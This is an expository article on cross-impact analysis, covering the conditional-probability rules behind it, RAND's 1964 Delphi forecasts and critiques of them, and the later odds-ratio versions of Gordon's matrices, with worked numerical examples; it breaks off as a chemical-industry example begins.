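# Cross-impact analysis from Cold War futures studies to AI scenario models

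## Cross-impact analysis and the probability rules behind it

Cross-impact analysis is a method for forecasting a set of events together. Experts estimate the probability of each event and how its occurrence would change the probabilities of the others, and a calculation combines these estimates. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966, and planners have since applied it to air traffic in Paris, nuclear power, the European car industry and Canadian timber. Several recent estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence, and of when very capable AI will arrive, also use conditional probabilities to link people's judgments about single steps, so the same rules of probability apply to them.

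Cross-impact analysis grew out of a gap in the Delphi method, which forecasts events one at a time. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), a manual for futures researchers, traces cross-impact analysis to the question "can forecasting be based on perceptions about how future events may interact?" Gordon gives the example of the first atomic reactor to produce power. Many earlier scientific, political and economic events made it possible, and it affected many later ones.

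Planners need to know how likely events are to occur together, but they can't work this out from a separate forecast for each event. If one event has a probability of 0.50 and another 0.60, the probability that both occur could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

### The parts of a study

Suppose a car maker looks ten years ahead and cares about two events. Event A is that the capital city bans petrol cars from its centre. Event B is that electric cars outsell petrol cars across the country. A real list would be longer, since most studies have between 10 and 40 events, according to Gordon. The choice of events matters because the analysis can't account for an influence missing from the list.

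An expert then gives each event an initial probability, without assuming whether any other event in the set has happened. Here, A has an initial probability of 0.50 and B has 0.60. Gordon uses these numbers for two unnamed events; the cars are invented to make the example easier to follow.

The analyst next builds the cross-impact matrix, a table that shows how the occurrence of one event changes the probability of another. For every ordered pair of events, the analyst asks how probable the second would be if the first occurred. Suppose the expert raises the probability of the ban from 0.50 to 0.75 assuming electric cars have taken the lead, and the probability of electric cars taking the lead from 0.60 to 0.90 assuming a ban.

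| If this event occurs | Its initial probability | A becomes | B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: petrol cars banned from the centre | 0.50 | – | 0.90 |
| B: electric cars outsell petrol cars | 0.60 | 0.75 | – |

The last part is a set of revised probabilities. Large studies usually get them by Monte Carlo simulation, running a model many times with random draws and counting how often each result appears. With only two events, they can be calculated by hand. For example, if a new subsidy raises the probability of B from 0.60 to 0.80, the revised probability of A is 0.625. Analysts run a matrix largely to get answers like this. Helmer (1977), in *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling*, valued the exercise for showing how sensitive the future is to input assumptions and policies, rather than for firm predictions.

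### Joint and conditional probability

The rules behind that 0.625 are easiest to see by counting. Picture 100 possible futures. B occurs in 60 of them. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the share of those 60 in which A occurs as well; at 0.75 that makes 45 futures. The joint probability of A and B, the probability that both occur, is therefore 0.45. This is the product rule, and it works from either end:

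P(A and B) = P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A)

From the other end, 0.90 × 0.50 is also 0.45. The remaining futures follow by subtraction.

| | B occurs | B does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A does not occur | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each of the four inner cells is a scenario, which in a cross-impact study means one complete combination of events that occur and events that do not. The expert's numbers are coherent because they all fit in a single table. If she had answered 0.70 instead of 0.90 for electric cars given a ban, the joint probability would have been 0.35 when calculated from the probability of a ban and 0.45 when calculated from the probability of electric cars, and no single table could contain both values.

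Rearranging the product rule gives P(A|B)/P(A) = P(B|A)/P(B). Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, define a cross-impact as this ratio, which must therefore be the same in both directions. In the example, given either event, the other becomes 1.5 times as likely. The ratio does not show which event comes first or which causes the other.

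Helmer used the same word for a causal effect, which reaches the second event in the following time period at the earliest. One event can affect another without being affected in return, or the two can affect each other in opposite directions. A ban might speed the adoption of electric cars, for example, while widespread adoption might make a ban seem unnecessary. An expert who judges these effects correctly will then fill the two matrix cells with numbers that break the product rule.

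To find the probability of A when B is uncertain, add up the two ways in which A can happen. This is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B)

The table gives P(A|not B) as 5 out of 40, or 0.125. So P(A) is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.40, which equals the initial 0.50. With the subsidy, the weights change to 0.80 and 0.20, and the sum becomes 0.625. This result assumes that the subsidy affects the ban only through car sales, which does not follow from the probability rules. If the subsidy also influenced the city council directly, the two conditional probabilities would change.

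With three events the product rule extends to the chain rule:

P(A,B,C) = P(A)P(B|A)P(C|A,B)

Let C be the closure of the car maker's last petrol-engine plant, with a probability of 0.80 once A and B have both happened. The probability that all three occur is then 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.36. The last factor, P(C|A,B), is conditional on two events together. A cross-impact matrix contains P(C|A) and P(C|B), but these do not determine P(C|A,B), which the matrix does not contain.

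The joint probability of three events can be underdetermined by a cross-impact matrix, meaning that different values fit the same inputs equally well. Suppose you toss two fair coins. Let A be heads on the first and B heads on the second, and let C occur when the coins differ. Every event has a probability of 0.50, and so does every event given any one of the others, yet A, B and C never all occur. If C instead occurs when the coins match, the matrix is the same, but all three events occur a quarter of the time. Multiplying the three initial probabilities gives 0.125, which is only one of the many values that fit. Gordon conceded that the important interactions in the real world may involve three or more events, and that asking about them would make collecting judgments vastly more complex.

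### The limits on a conditional probability

Once an expert has given two initial probabilities, she is no longer free to give any conditional probability she likes. The limits come from solving the law of total probability for P(A|B):

P(A|B) = [P(A) − P(A|not B)(1 − P(B))] / P(B)

The expert has already supplied P(A) and P(B). The only unknown on the right is P(A|not B), which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 makes P(A|B) as large as it can be, P(A)/P(B). Setting it to 1 makes P(A|B) as small as it can be. Hence

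[P(A) + P(B) − 1]/P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A)/P(B)

with 0 or 1 taking over wherever the formula strays outside them.

In Gordon's pair, A has an initial probability of 0.50 and B has one of 0.60, so the probability of A given B must lie between 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, and 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. If A occurs in 50 of 100 possible futures and B occurs in 60, both must occur together in at least 10 and at most 50. An expert who says that B would rule out A contradicts her own initial estimates. So does one who says that B would make A certain, unless she raises the initial probability of A to at least 0.60.

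Gordon left it to the panelists to resolve the inconsistency. They may not have properly accounted for B when they gave the initial 0.50, or they may have answered the conditional question carelessly, and only they can tell which. He considered what they learn from resolving it one of the main benefits of the exercise.

How many inconsistent estimates the limits catch depends on the probabilities of the events. If one event has a probability of 0.05 and another 0.50, the second can raise the probability of the first to at most 0.10, and experts asked about a dramatic link between the two may well give a higher figure. The test is much weaker for events with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, because the second can have any probability from 0 to 1 given the first. The test also applies to each cell separately, so every cell in a matrix can pass even if the matrix breaks the product rule. Jackson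 and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements that a whole set of probabilities must meet to be admissible, and expressed misgivings about the practice of the time.

### Two readings of an initial probability

All of this takes for granted that everyone knows what the initial 0.50 means, and in the cross-impact literature it has meant two things.

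An expert may judge each event as if the other events did not occur. Her 0.50 is then the probability of a ban in a country where electric cars have not taken the lead. Or she may already take the other events into account, in which case 0.50 is her overall probability of a ban, allowing for the chance that electric cars take the lead.

If the expert judged A in isolation, her 0.50 is P(A|not B). With P(A|B) still at 0.75 and the settled probability of B at 0.60, the probability of A is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.65. The limits of 0.17 and 0.83 no longer apply, and P(A|B) can take any value from 0 to 1. On the other reading, her 0.50 already accounts for whether B occurs, so the probability of A stays at 0.50.

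The purpose of the calculation therefore depends on which reading is used. With isolated judgments, the calculation adds influences that the experts deliberately left out. If the judgments already account for the other events, it should roughly reproduce the initial probabilities, and Gordon attributed any difference to inconsistent answers or to combinations of events that the pairwise questions missed. He used isolated judgments in his first application and later called the alternative more elegant. Helmer's instructions don't fully match either reading. He asked for "surprise-free" initial estimates, to be altered as other developments occurred, but he also expected a large number of runs to produce approximately the initial probabilities.

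Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, argues that experts should take the other events into account when they estimate an event's probability. To judge one event in isolation, an expert must keep the state of every other event in mind, which amounts to giving the probability of an entire scenario, and people cannot do that for a long list. The argument is persuasive for a list of 20 events but much less so for three. He acknowledges the drawback that nobody can check how much the other events influenced an all-things-considered estimate of 0.50, whereas the assumptions behind an isolated judgment are explicit.

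### Incoherence, shortcuts and false precision

Three failures recur in criticism of cross-impact studies.

Conditional probabilities are incoherent when they cannot all be true together. Gordon's teaching example, on the future of the chemical industry, contains such a pair. It gives sixfold growth in the use of plastics a probability of 0.15 and greater government intervention in innovation a probability of 0.20. Growth in plastics raises the probability of intervention to 0.30, while intervention lowers the probability of growth in plastics to 0.10. Both conditional probabilities lie within the limits, but the product rule gives a joint probability of 0.045 using the first (0.15 × 0.30) and 0.02 using the second (0.20 × 0.10). The two estimates make sense as causal claims, since more plastic could well provoke regulation and regulation could hold plastic back, which is probably how such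 pairs get into a matrix. Roponen and Salo remark that fully consistent estimates are not easy for any expert. Panula-Ontto warns that repeated adjustment to correct inconsistencies can become an "abstract number-placement puzzle" whose solution no longer reflects what the experts believe.

Elicitation is the process of getting numerical judgments from people, and an elicitation shortcut asks experts fewer or easier questions but leaves out information the model needs. Shortcuts are tempting because a list of n events has n² − n ordered pairs, so 10 events require 90 conditional judgments and 40 events require 1,560. Gordon observed that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Asking about whole scenarios would take even more questions, since 10 events have 1,024 possible scenarios and 40 have about a trillion. One shortcut is to skip the pairs that seem unrelated and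 enter P(A|B) = P(A). Panula-Ontto points out that this is not a safe default. The value is always within the limits for two events alone, but a third event can make it wrong. If B guarantees C, and C rules out A, then P(A|B) is 0, even if A and B looked unrelated to the person who skipped the question.

False precision means stating a result more exactly than its inputs can support, as with the 0.625 for the petrol ban. If the expert who answered 0.75 would have been just as content with 0.65 or 0.80, the revised probability could be anything from 0.575 to 0.65, and the third decimal place is only a product of the arithmetic. Panula-Ontto assumes that experts can estimate such quantities only roughly, and wants analysts to focus on whether a probability rises or falls. Helmer had already written that the forecasts a cross-impact model produces are "no better than the inputs".

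## RAND's 1964 Delphi forecasts

Gordon and Helmer ran a large Delphi survey about the next 50 years, and two years later they devised cross-impact analysis to address one of the survey's weaknesses. Helmer was on the staff of the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force, and Gordon was a consultant there.

RAND had developed Delphi in the early 1950s to get a reliable consensus from experts where there was no hard evidence, according to Khodyakov (2023). Norman Dalkey and Helmer published one of the early Delphi experiments in 1963. Seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether it included the correct number.

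### Four rounds of questions

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels for the 50-year survey, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 35 RAND staff and 7 RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 members per panel responded in each round.

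In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. They reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each panelist divided 100 percentage points among several time periods for each item. From this they calculated the year by which that panelist gave the event an even chance of having happened. They reported the median of these years and the two quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers.

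The panel's initial median forecast for widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050, with quartiles of 1984 and 2050. In the third round, the researchers told the panel that opinions diverged, reworded the item, and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to give a reason. The median fell to 2000. In the last round, panelists read that the majority expected such use by 2000 and that a minority expected it later because research on the drugs had barely begun and public hostility would slow it down. The minority's argument had no visible effect, and the median dropped again, to 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

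Answers converged somewhat on most of the questions that the researchers repeated. The gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size but remained wide. On average, it was about as long as the time from 1964 to the median date, so an event with a median of 2000 would have quartiles of roughly 1988 and 2024. Several panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent sure an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it even odds.

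### What the panels expected and what happened

| Forecast | Median | Quartiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers took over much routine ordering and scheduling; people kept most planning decisions |
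| Widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Use of antidepressants grew greatly after the late 1980s, but as a treatment for illness |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by 2000 |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000; general-purpose programs that could read and answer such tests came in the 2020s |
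| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by 2000; vaccines still worked disease by disease |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors reported in 2000 that gene therapy had restored children's immune systems |

The satellite and gene forecasts did well. The forecasts for fusion, general immunisation and the intelligent machine were clearly wrong. At the usual ratio, panelists who gave the machine an even chance by 1990 would have given it a 90 percent chance by about 2011, which was also too early. Whether the other two forecasts were right depends on how you read them.

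The automation panel also expected office automation to displace 25 percent of the workforce, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. Almost all its members thought the resulting unemployment would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. But clerical employment in the United States grew through the 1970s.

The space panel's forecasts were accurate for the next few years and much too optimistic after that. Its median for a crewed Moon landing fell between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Gordon and Helmer attributed the close agreement on near dates to the firm timetable that the space specialists expected to keep. But the panel also expected a permanent Moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, which both depended on continued government funding. The population panel's forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, about a billion too low.

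RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the 1964 predictions came true, and mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives. Oral contraceptives were easy to predict, since American regulators had approved the pill in 1960. These examples don't establish a hit rate, which would require judging dozens of predictions as hard to assess as the one about personality drugs.

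### Sackman's attack on Delphi

Ten years after the survey, RAND published an attack on the method by one of its own researchers. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method failed to meet professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people.

He objected that vague questions produced ambiguous results. Gordon and Helmer had admitted that perhaps a majority of the questions in their own survey were ambiguous. One panelist complained that people who agreed about all the technology and politics might still give opposite answers because they read the question differently. Partway through, the researchers replaced the original item on machine intelligence, "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", with the IQ test, and they later added a note on what "comprehends" meant. These changes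 made the question much better, but they also meant that the early and late answers were about different events.

Sackman complained that Delphi researchers had no systematic, repeatable way of choosing experts. He added that experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers in many cases. Half of the 1964 respondents had ties to RAND, and some people volunteered answers for panels other than their own. Gordon and Helmer accepted that less informed estimates had diluted the expert ones, and proposed that future panelists rate their own competence on each question.

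He also thought the convergence came from "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". A panelist may move towards the median because they learned something from the others or only because they dislike being the odd one out, and the final quartiles look the same in both cases. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that feedback exerted a mild, anonymous social pressure, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

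The underlying problem was that nobody was checking the forecasts. Sackman argued that the accuracy of the answers would remain suspect as long as researchers did not tie their questions to outcomes that others could verify. He wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally, though he allowed that it might have some value as an informal exercise.

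He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not systematically compare the method with trend extrapolation, simulation or other forecasting methods. That comparison matters to planners, who have to use some method. Gordon and Helmer had argued in 1964 that the objections to Delphi applied even more strongly to less systematic uses of intuitive judgment.

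Other defenders denied that Delphi's purpose was accuracy. Joseph Coates, an American technology analyst, replied to Sackman in 1975 that Delphi sought deliberative judgment, not data. According to a research abstract from the Institute for the Future, which Helmer headed in the early 1970s, futures forecasting differs from scientific prediction in purpose, not rigour. Oxenfeldt (1973) observed in *Futurism* that futurists rejected accuracy as a standard altogether and would knowingly make forecasts that were almost certain to be wrong if they thought the issue vital.

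This defence is fair for a survey used to start a discussion, but weak for a table of median dates. Helmer wanted more than discussion. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), he hoped to replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with craftsmanlike analysis. If planners are to rely on the dates, someone has to check how accurate they are.

### Tests against other group methods

RAND researchers had already begun to do this, using questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported experiments from the spring and summer of 1968 with 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly university students. The groups estimated about 350 quantities in all, of the kind found in an almanac. Some groups discussed their estimates face to face, while others received anonymous feedback between rounds. More often than not, discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it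 more accurate.

Almanac questions are a convenient but rough substitute for forecasts, because somebody already knows the answers. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, therefore added 40 predictions about the near future, 32 of which they could later score. Both the spread of a group's answers and the group's rating of its own knowledge were more closely related to its accuracy on the predictions than on the almanac questions.

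That is some evidence against Sackman, because it suggests that agreement can be informative. But it doesn't show that producing agreement makes a forecast better. People who independently give similar answers may be drawing on good information, but if they answer after seeing the group's median, part of the similarity comes from the procedure. Dalkey noted in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that answers usually converged, with a wide initial spread shrinking from round to round.

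Later reviewers disagreed about what the experiments showed. Fred Woudenberg, in 1991, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of judgment, and thought that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. Gene Rowe and George Wright counted results in 1999 and were more favourable. In 12 studies, Delphi beat the pooled answers of people who had not interacted, while it lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. On that count, Delphi is probably a better way to pool guesses than a meeting, at least for questions that researchers can score soon afterwards, but the count is weak evidence about its accuracy for dates 30 years away.

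### Forecasting events one at a time

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' main forecasts into a picture of the world in 1984, with 4.3 billion people, automatic translating machines, widespread use of personality-control drugs and a permanent base on the Moon. A second picture added developments up to 2000. Gordon and Helmer chose each item by its own median date, and no panel had judged whether the items were consistent with one another.

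If ten independent developments each have a probability of 0.70, the probability that all ten will occur is less than 0.03, so a scenario made up entirely of likely events can itself be very unlikely.

Some of the events in these pictures probably made others less likely. The picture of 2000 included a universal language that had evolved through automated communication, although the picture of 1984 already included automatic translators. In the automation panel's last questionnaire, the researchers relayed the objection that automated communication would make a universal language less necessary. This objection describes what would later be called a cross-impact, but the survey could use it only as a reason for someone to change a date.

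The panels also worked separately on overlapping subjects. Most population panelists thought that too little progress in producing and distributing food would limit the fall in death rates. The science panel, however, expected commercial synthetic protein within about 40 years and large-scale ocean farming after that. Gordon and Helmer had to compare the two sets of forecasts themselves afterward. They wondered whether the population figures would have stayed so low if the panel had gone through another round or two.

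Only the weapons panel systematically gave separate dates for different circumstances. It estimated when each weapon would be ready under existing policy and under a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. In the final round, the panelists gave a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme. Precision, measured by the gap between the quartiles, was typically 30 percent lower for these forecasts than for those that assumed existing policy. Gordon and Helmer attributed the lower precision to uncertainty about whether a crash programme would happen. Separate dates would be more useful to a planner who could influence that decision.

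### Kahn's scenarios and the refusal of probabilities

Herman Kahn, a strategist who left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, studied the future by writing scenarios. These were narratives of how one event might lead to another, such as a political crisis growing into a nuclear war, and not cells in a table of combinations. The writer had to explain why each event followed from those before it, which Delphi panelists were not asked to do. But a coherent story can still be improbable, and adding detail can lower its probability and cannot raise it.

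Kahn also made ordinary forecasts. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that each would arrive before 2000. An evaluation by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving found that about 45 percent did. If Kahn and Wiener meant that they expected 90 or more to arrive, this result suggests extreme overconfidence. The evaluation tested single forecasts, not the narratives.

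Many later scenario planners refused to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, advised against using probabilities in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) because readers would then take only the most likely scenario seriously. Planners wrote several scenarios to prepare for more than one future. Giving four scenarios probabilities that add up to 100 percent also implies that one of them will happen, but as Oxenfeldt remarked, even a large set of alternative futures is likely to leave out the one that occurs. And futurists often wrote about a disaster to prevent it, so they had little reason to regard it as a mistake when the disaster didn't happen.

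Planners still need probabilities, even if these are good reasons not to put a number on a detailed story. A city deciding how high to build a flood wall has to weigh the cost against the chance of a flood, and a planner who gives four scenarios equal attention may treat them as equally likely without having judged whether they are. Gordon and Helmer wanted to keep the numbers, and they did so with cross-impact analysis.

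## Gordon's cross-impact matrices, 1966 to 1994

Cross-impact analysis began as a card game. Gordon and Helmer designed *Future* for Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, an American metals company, which gave away many thousands of copies as promotional gifts. Each card described one future event and gave its probability, which came largely from the designers' own judgment. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events. The card might raise the probability of event 12 by 10 percent and lower that of event 53 by 15 percent, and it gave a brief reason for each change. At the end, one stack of cards held the events that had happened and another held the rest.

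Players could also invest in an event they wanted, much as a company funds research. Gordon noted that the best investment might be in a different event that would make the wanted one more likely. A card could affect only events that were still undecided, so if event 12 had already failed to happen, a later card in its favour had no effect. The computer versions kept this rule, which has a large effect on their results.

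### The 1968 program

Gordon and a co-author, Hayward, programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, sets out the arithmetic. For every pair of events, Gordon and Hayward estimated three things. The mode was whether the first event would help or hinder the second. The strength was how much it would do so, on a scale from 0 to 1. The time lag was how long the effect would take to be felt. A quadratic formula then adjusted the second event's probability, and it can be written as

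P′ = P + kS × (t − m)/t × P(1 − P)

P is the probability before the adjustment and P′ the probability after it. The mode, k, is +1 for help and −1 for hindrance, and S is the strength. The forecast extends t years ahead, and the first event happens in year m.

Suppose an event has a 0.50 probability of happening within 20 years, and a second event makes it more likely, at full strength. If the second event happens immediately, the probability rises to 0.75. If it happens in year 10, only half the effect remains and the probability rises to 0.625. If it happens in year 20, the probability stays at 0.50.

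The program picked an event at random and compared its probability with a random number to determine whether it occurred. The formula adjusted the probabilities of the other events only if it did. The program repeated this until it had tested every event, which completed one scenario. The order was random except that the program first tested the events Gordon and Hayward had marked as necessary predecessors of others. After 1,000 runs, an event's revised probability was the share of runs in which it had occurred.

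After a thousand runs, a revised probability of 0.20 would have a standard error of about 0.013, so a shift of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Schindler also reports an objection by another critic, Johnson, that a statistically significant shift may be too small to matter for policy.

Gordon and Hayward tried the program on two problems: the American decision to deploy the Minuteman nuclear missile, and the future of transport as technology and social attitudes changed. They supplied the estimates for both themselves. Minuteman missiles had been in service since 1962, so Gordon and Hayward knew the outcome when they chose their numbers, and a good match with history would have been very weak evidence for the method.

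In the transport example, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other future mode. Gordon and Hayward concluded that changing customer preferences, social customs and technological innovations might favour such trains. Schindler calls this an elaborate way of restating the shift in probability. That seems right. The probability rose because Gordon and Hayward had entered influences in the trains' favour, and the run could not show whether those influences were real.

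The matrix was more useful for comparing policies. Gordon and Hayward raised the initial probabilities of events that a policy would promote, ran the matrix again and looked at which other probabilities changed. An analyst could do this without claiming that any single probability was correct, although the direction of a change still depended on the estimated influences between events.

They acknowledged that they had chosen the quadratic formula because it was convenient and intuitively appealing, and they saw little justification for assuming that mode, strength and time lag acted linearly. They also thought it an oversimplification to assume that an event's failure to occur had no effect. They recommended that future studies get the estimates from a group, using a method such as Delphi.

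### Enzer's objections and the switch to odds

Selwyn Enzer, who worked with Gordon at the Institute for the Future, took up that recommendation in *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques* (1970). He used the spread of the panelists' answers as a measure of uncertainty, which the 1968 version had lacked. He kept the quadratic formula for the time being but objected that it restricted the size of an impact for no good reason.

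The formula allows the largest change to an event with a probability of 0.50. It can't make a very unlikely event likely or a very likely one unlikely. Enzer instead multiplied the event's odds, its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In his example, an event has a probability of 0.20. The quadratic can raise that to 0.36 at most, but multiplying the odds by 20 raises it to 0.83. The other rows below follow from the same two formulas.

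| Initial probability | Most the quadratic can raise it to | Odds multiplied by 20 | Least the quadratic can lower it to | Odds divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The bottom row is the worst for a planner. If a treaty has a 95 percent chance of being signed and one of the parties then collapses, the program can't lower that chance below 90 percent.

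Enzer also objected to how the program treats events that fail to occur. An expert who gives event A a probability of 0.50 may already have allowed for the chance that event B will occur and make A more likely. The program raises A's probability when B occurs but never lowers it when B fails to occur, so in that case it counts B's effect twice. Enzer conceded that people may find it hard to estimate the effect of something not happening.

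*Cross-Impact Techniques in Technology Assessment* (1971) switched to odds and included the effect of an event not occurring. Panelists could estimate that effect directly, or the computer could derive it from their other answers using the law of total probability. If the derived probability fell below 0 or rose above 1, the computer moved it to the nearest possible value and recalculated the panelists' estimate to fit.

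In the earlier example, the petrol ban has a probability of 0.50 and electric cars have 0.60. If the panelists say that electric cars would make the ban certain, the ban's probability without them would have to be −0.25. Enzer's computer would set that to 0 and change the panelists' 1.00 to 0.83. He assumed that they had the right idea but the wrong number. Adjusting the numbers by computer is quicker than going back to the panelists, as Gordon did, but nobody learns why the numbers conflicted.

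Other critics objected to how the 1968 program handled combinations of events. Norman Dalkey, the RAND Delphi researcher, pointed out that estimates for pairs of events were not enough to assess the probability of a whole scenario. Mitchell and Tydeman, who developed a rival version of the method, complained that nothing in the procedure preserved even the basic probability relationships within a pair. Enzer's limits on single estimates only partly fixed this, and the problem remained in Gordon's 1994 manual.

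### The odds-ratio procedure

The manual demonstrates the odds version on a matrix of four unnamed events. Each row below shows what one event's probability becomes if another event occurs.

| Event affected | Initial probability | If 1 occurs | If 2 occurs | If 3 occurs | If 4 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
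| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

Event 1 has an initial probability of 0.25, so its odds are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If event 2 occurs, the probability of event 1 rises to 0.60 and its odds rise to 1.50. The odds ratio is 1.50/0.33, or 4.5. Whenever event 2 occurs in a run before event 1 is decided, the program multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5.

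If event 2 does not occur, the program needs a different ratio. Gordon gets it from the law of total probability, which gives event 1 a probability of (0.25 − 0.40 × 0.60)/0.60, or about 0.017, down from its initial 0.25. That near-zero probability follows from the arithmetic, not from any expert's direct estimate, because 0.60 is very close to the highest answer that the initial probabilities permit. An answer of 0.55 would have given 0.05, three times as high.

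The rest of the method resembles the 1968 program. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it occurs, and adjusts the odds of the events still to come. After many runs, the frequency with which each event occurred becomes its new probability. When several events have already occurred, Enzer's version multiplies their ratios together. If events 1 and 4 both occur before event 2 is decided, event 2's odds of 0.67 are multiplied by 1.5 and then by 3.5, which gives a probability of 0.78, although the matrix contains no expert estimate for that combination.

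*Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) compared Monte Carlo simulation with difference equations, which revise the probabilities without random draws. The choice of technique could change the ranking of events by expected impact. The Monte Carlo results were closer to the decision makers' own view of the world, which may reassure them but doesn't make the results more accurate.

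### Six pairs that break the product rule

All 12 conditional probabilities in Gordon's four-event matrix lie within the permitted limits, and Enzer's computer would not have changed any of them. But a matrix within these limits can still violate the product rule, which Gordon does not check in the manual. The results below are new calculations from his numbers.

| Pair of events | Joint probability from the first event | Joint probability from the second event |
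|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 |

All six pairs fail the product rule. The experts may have rounded the inputs, which are all multiples of 0.05, but rounding could explain only the gap for events 1 and 4. Events 1 and 2 need a large correction. If event 1 raises the probability of event 2 to 0.50, then event 2 must raise the probability of event 1 to 0.31, not 0.60. If the 0.60 is right, then event 1 must raise the probability of event 2 to 0.96.

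The limits are too wide to reveal this. With initial probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40, the probability that both events occur could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. That range includes both 0.125 and 0.24, even though at most one of them can be correct.

In three of the pairs, the answers give influences in opposite directions. For example, event 1 makes event 3 more likely, but event 3 makes event 1 less likely. These answers can't be ordinary conditional probabilities, because if learning of one event raises the probability of another, learning of the second must also raise the probability of the first.

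Running the matrix doesn't reveal the problem. If it contained only events 1 and 2, the program would decide event 1 first in half the runs, and both events would occur in 12.5 percent of those. In the other half it would decide event 2 first, and both would occur in 24 percent. Overall, both would occur in about 18 percent of runs, which matches neither of the expert's answers. Yet event 1 would occur in 25 percent of all runs and event 2 in 40 percent, apart from sampling error.

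Gordon treated a difference between the initial and final probabilities as a possible sign of inconsistent judgments. In this case the judgments are badly inconsistent, but there is no difference. The output is always coherent because it comes from counting completed scenarios, and that coherence can give an analyst unwarranted confidence in the input.

These numbers are a teaching example, and Gordon doesn't name the events or the people who made the estimates, so we can't tell from them how often real panels break the product rule. But the example does show that an analyst could follow the manual correctly and never find out that the estimates break the rule.

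### Why the simulation halves the expert's answer

The manual's longer example is about the chemical industry. Gordon imagines experts estimating five events that might occur by 2000.

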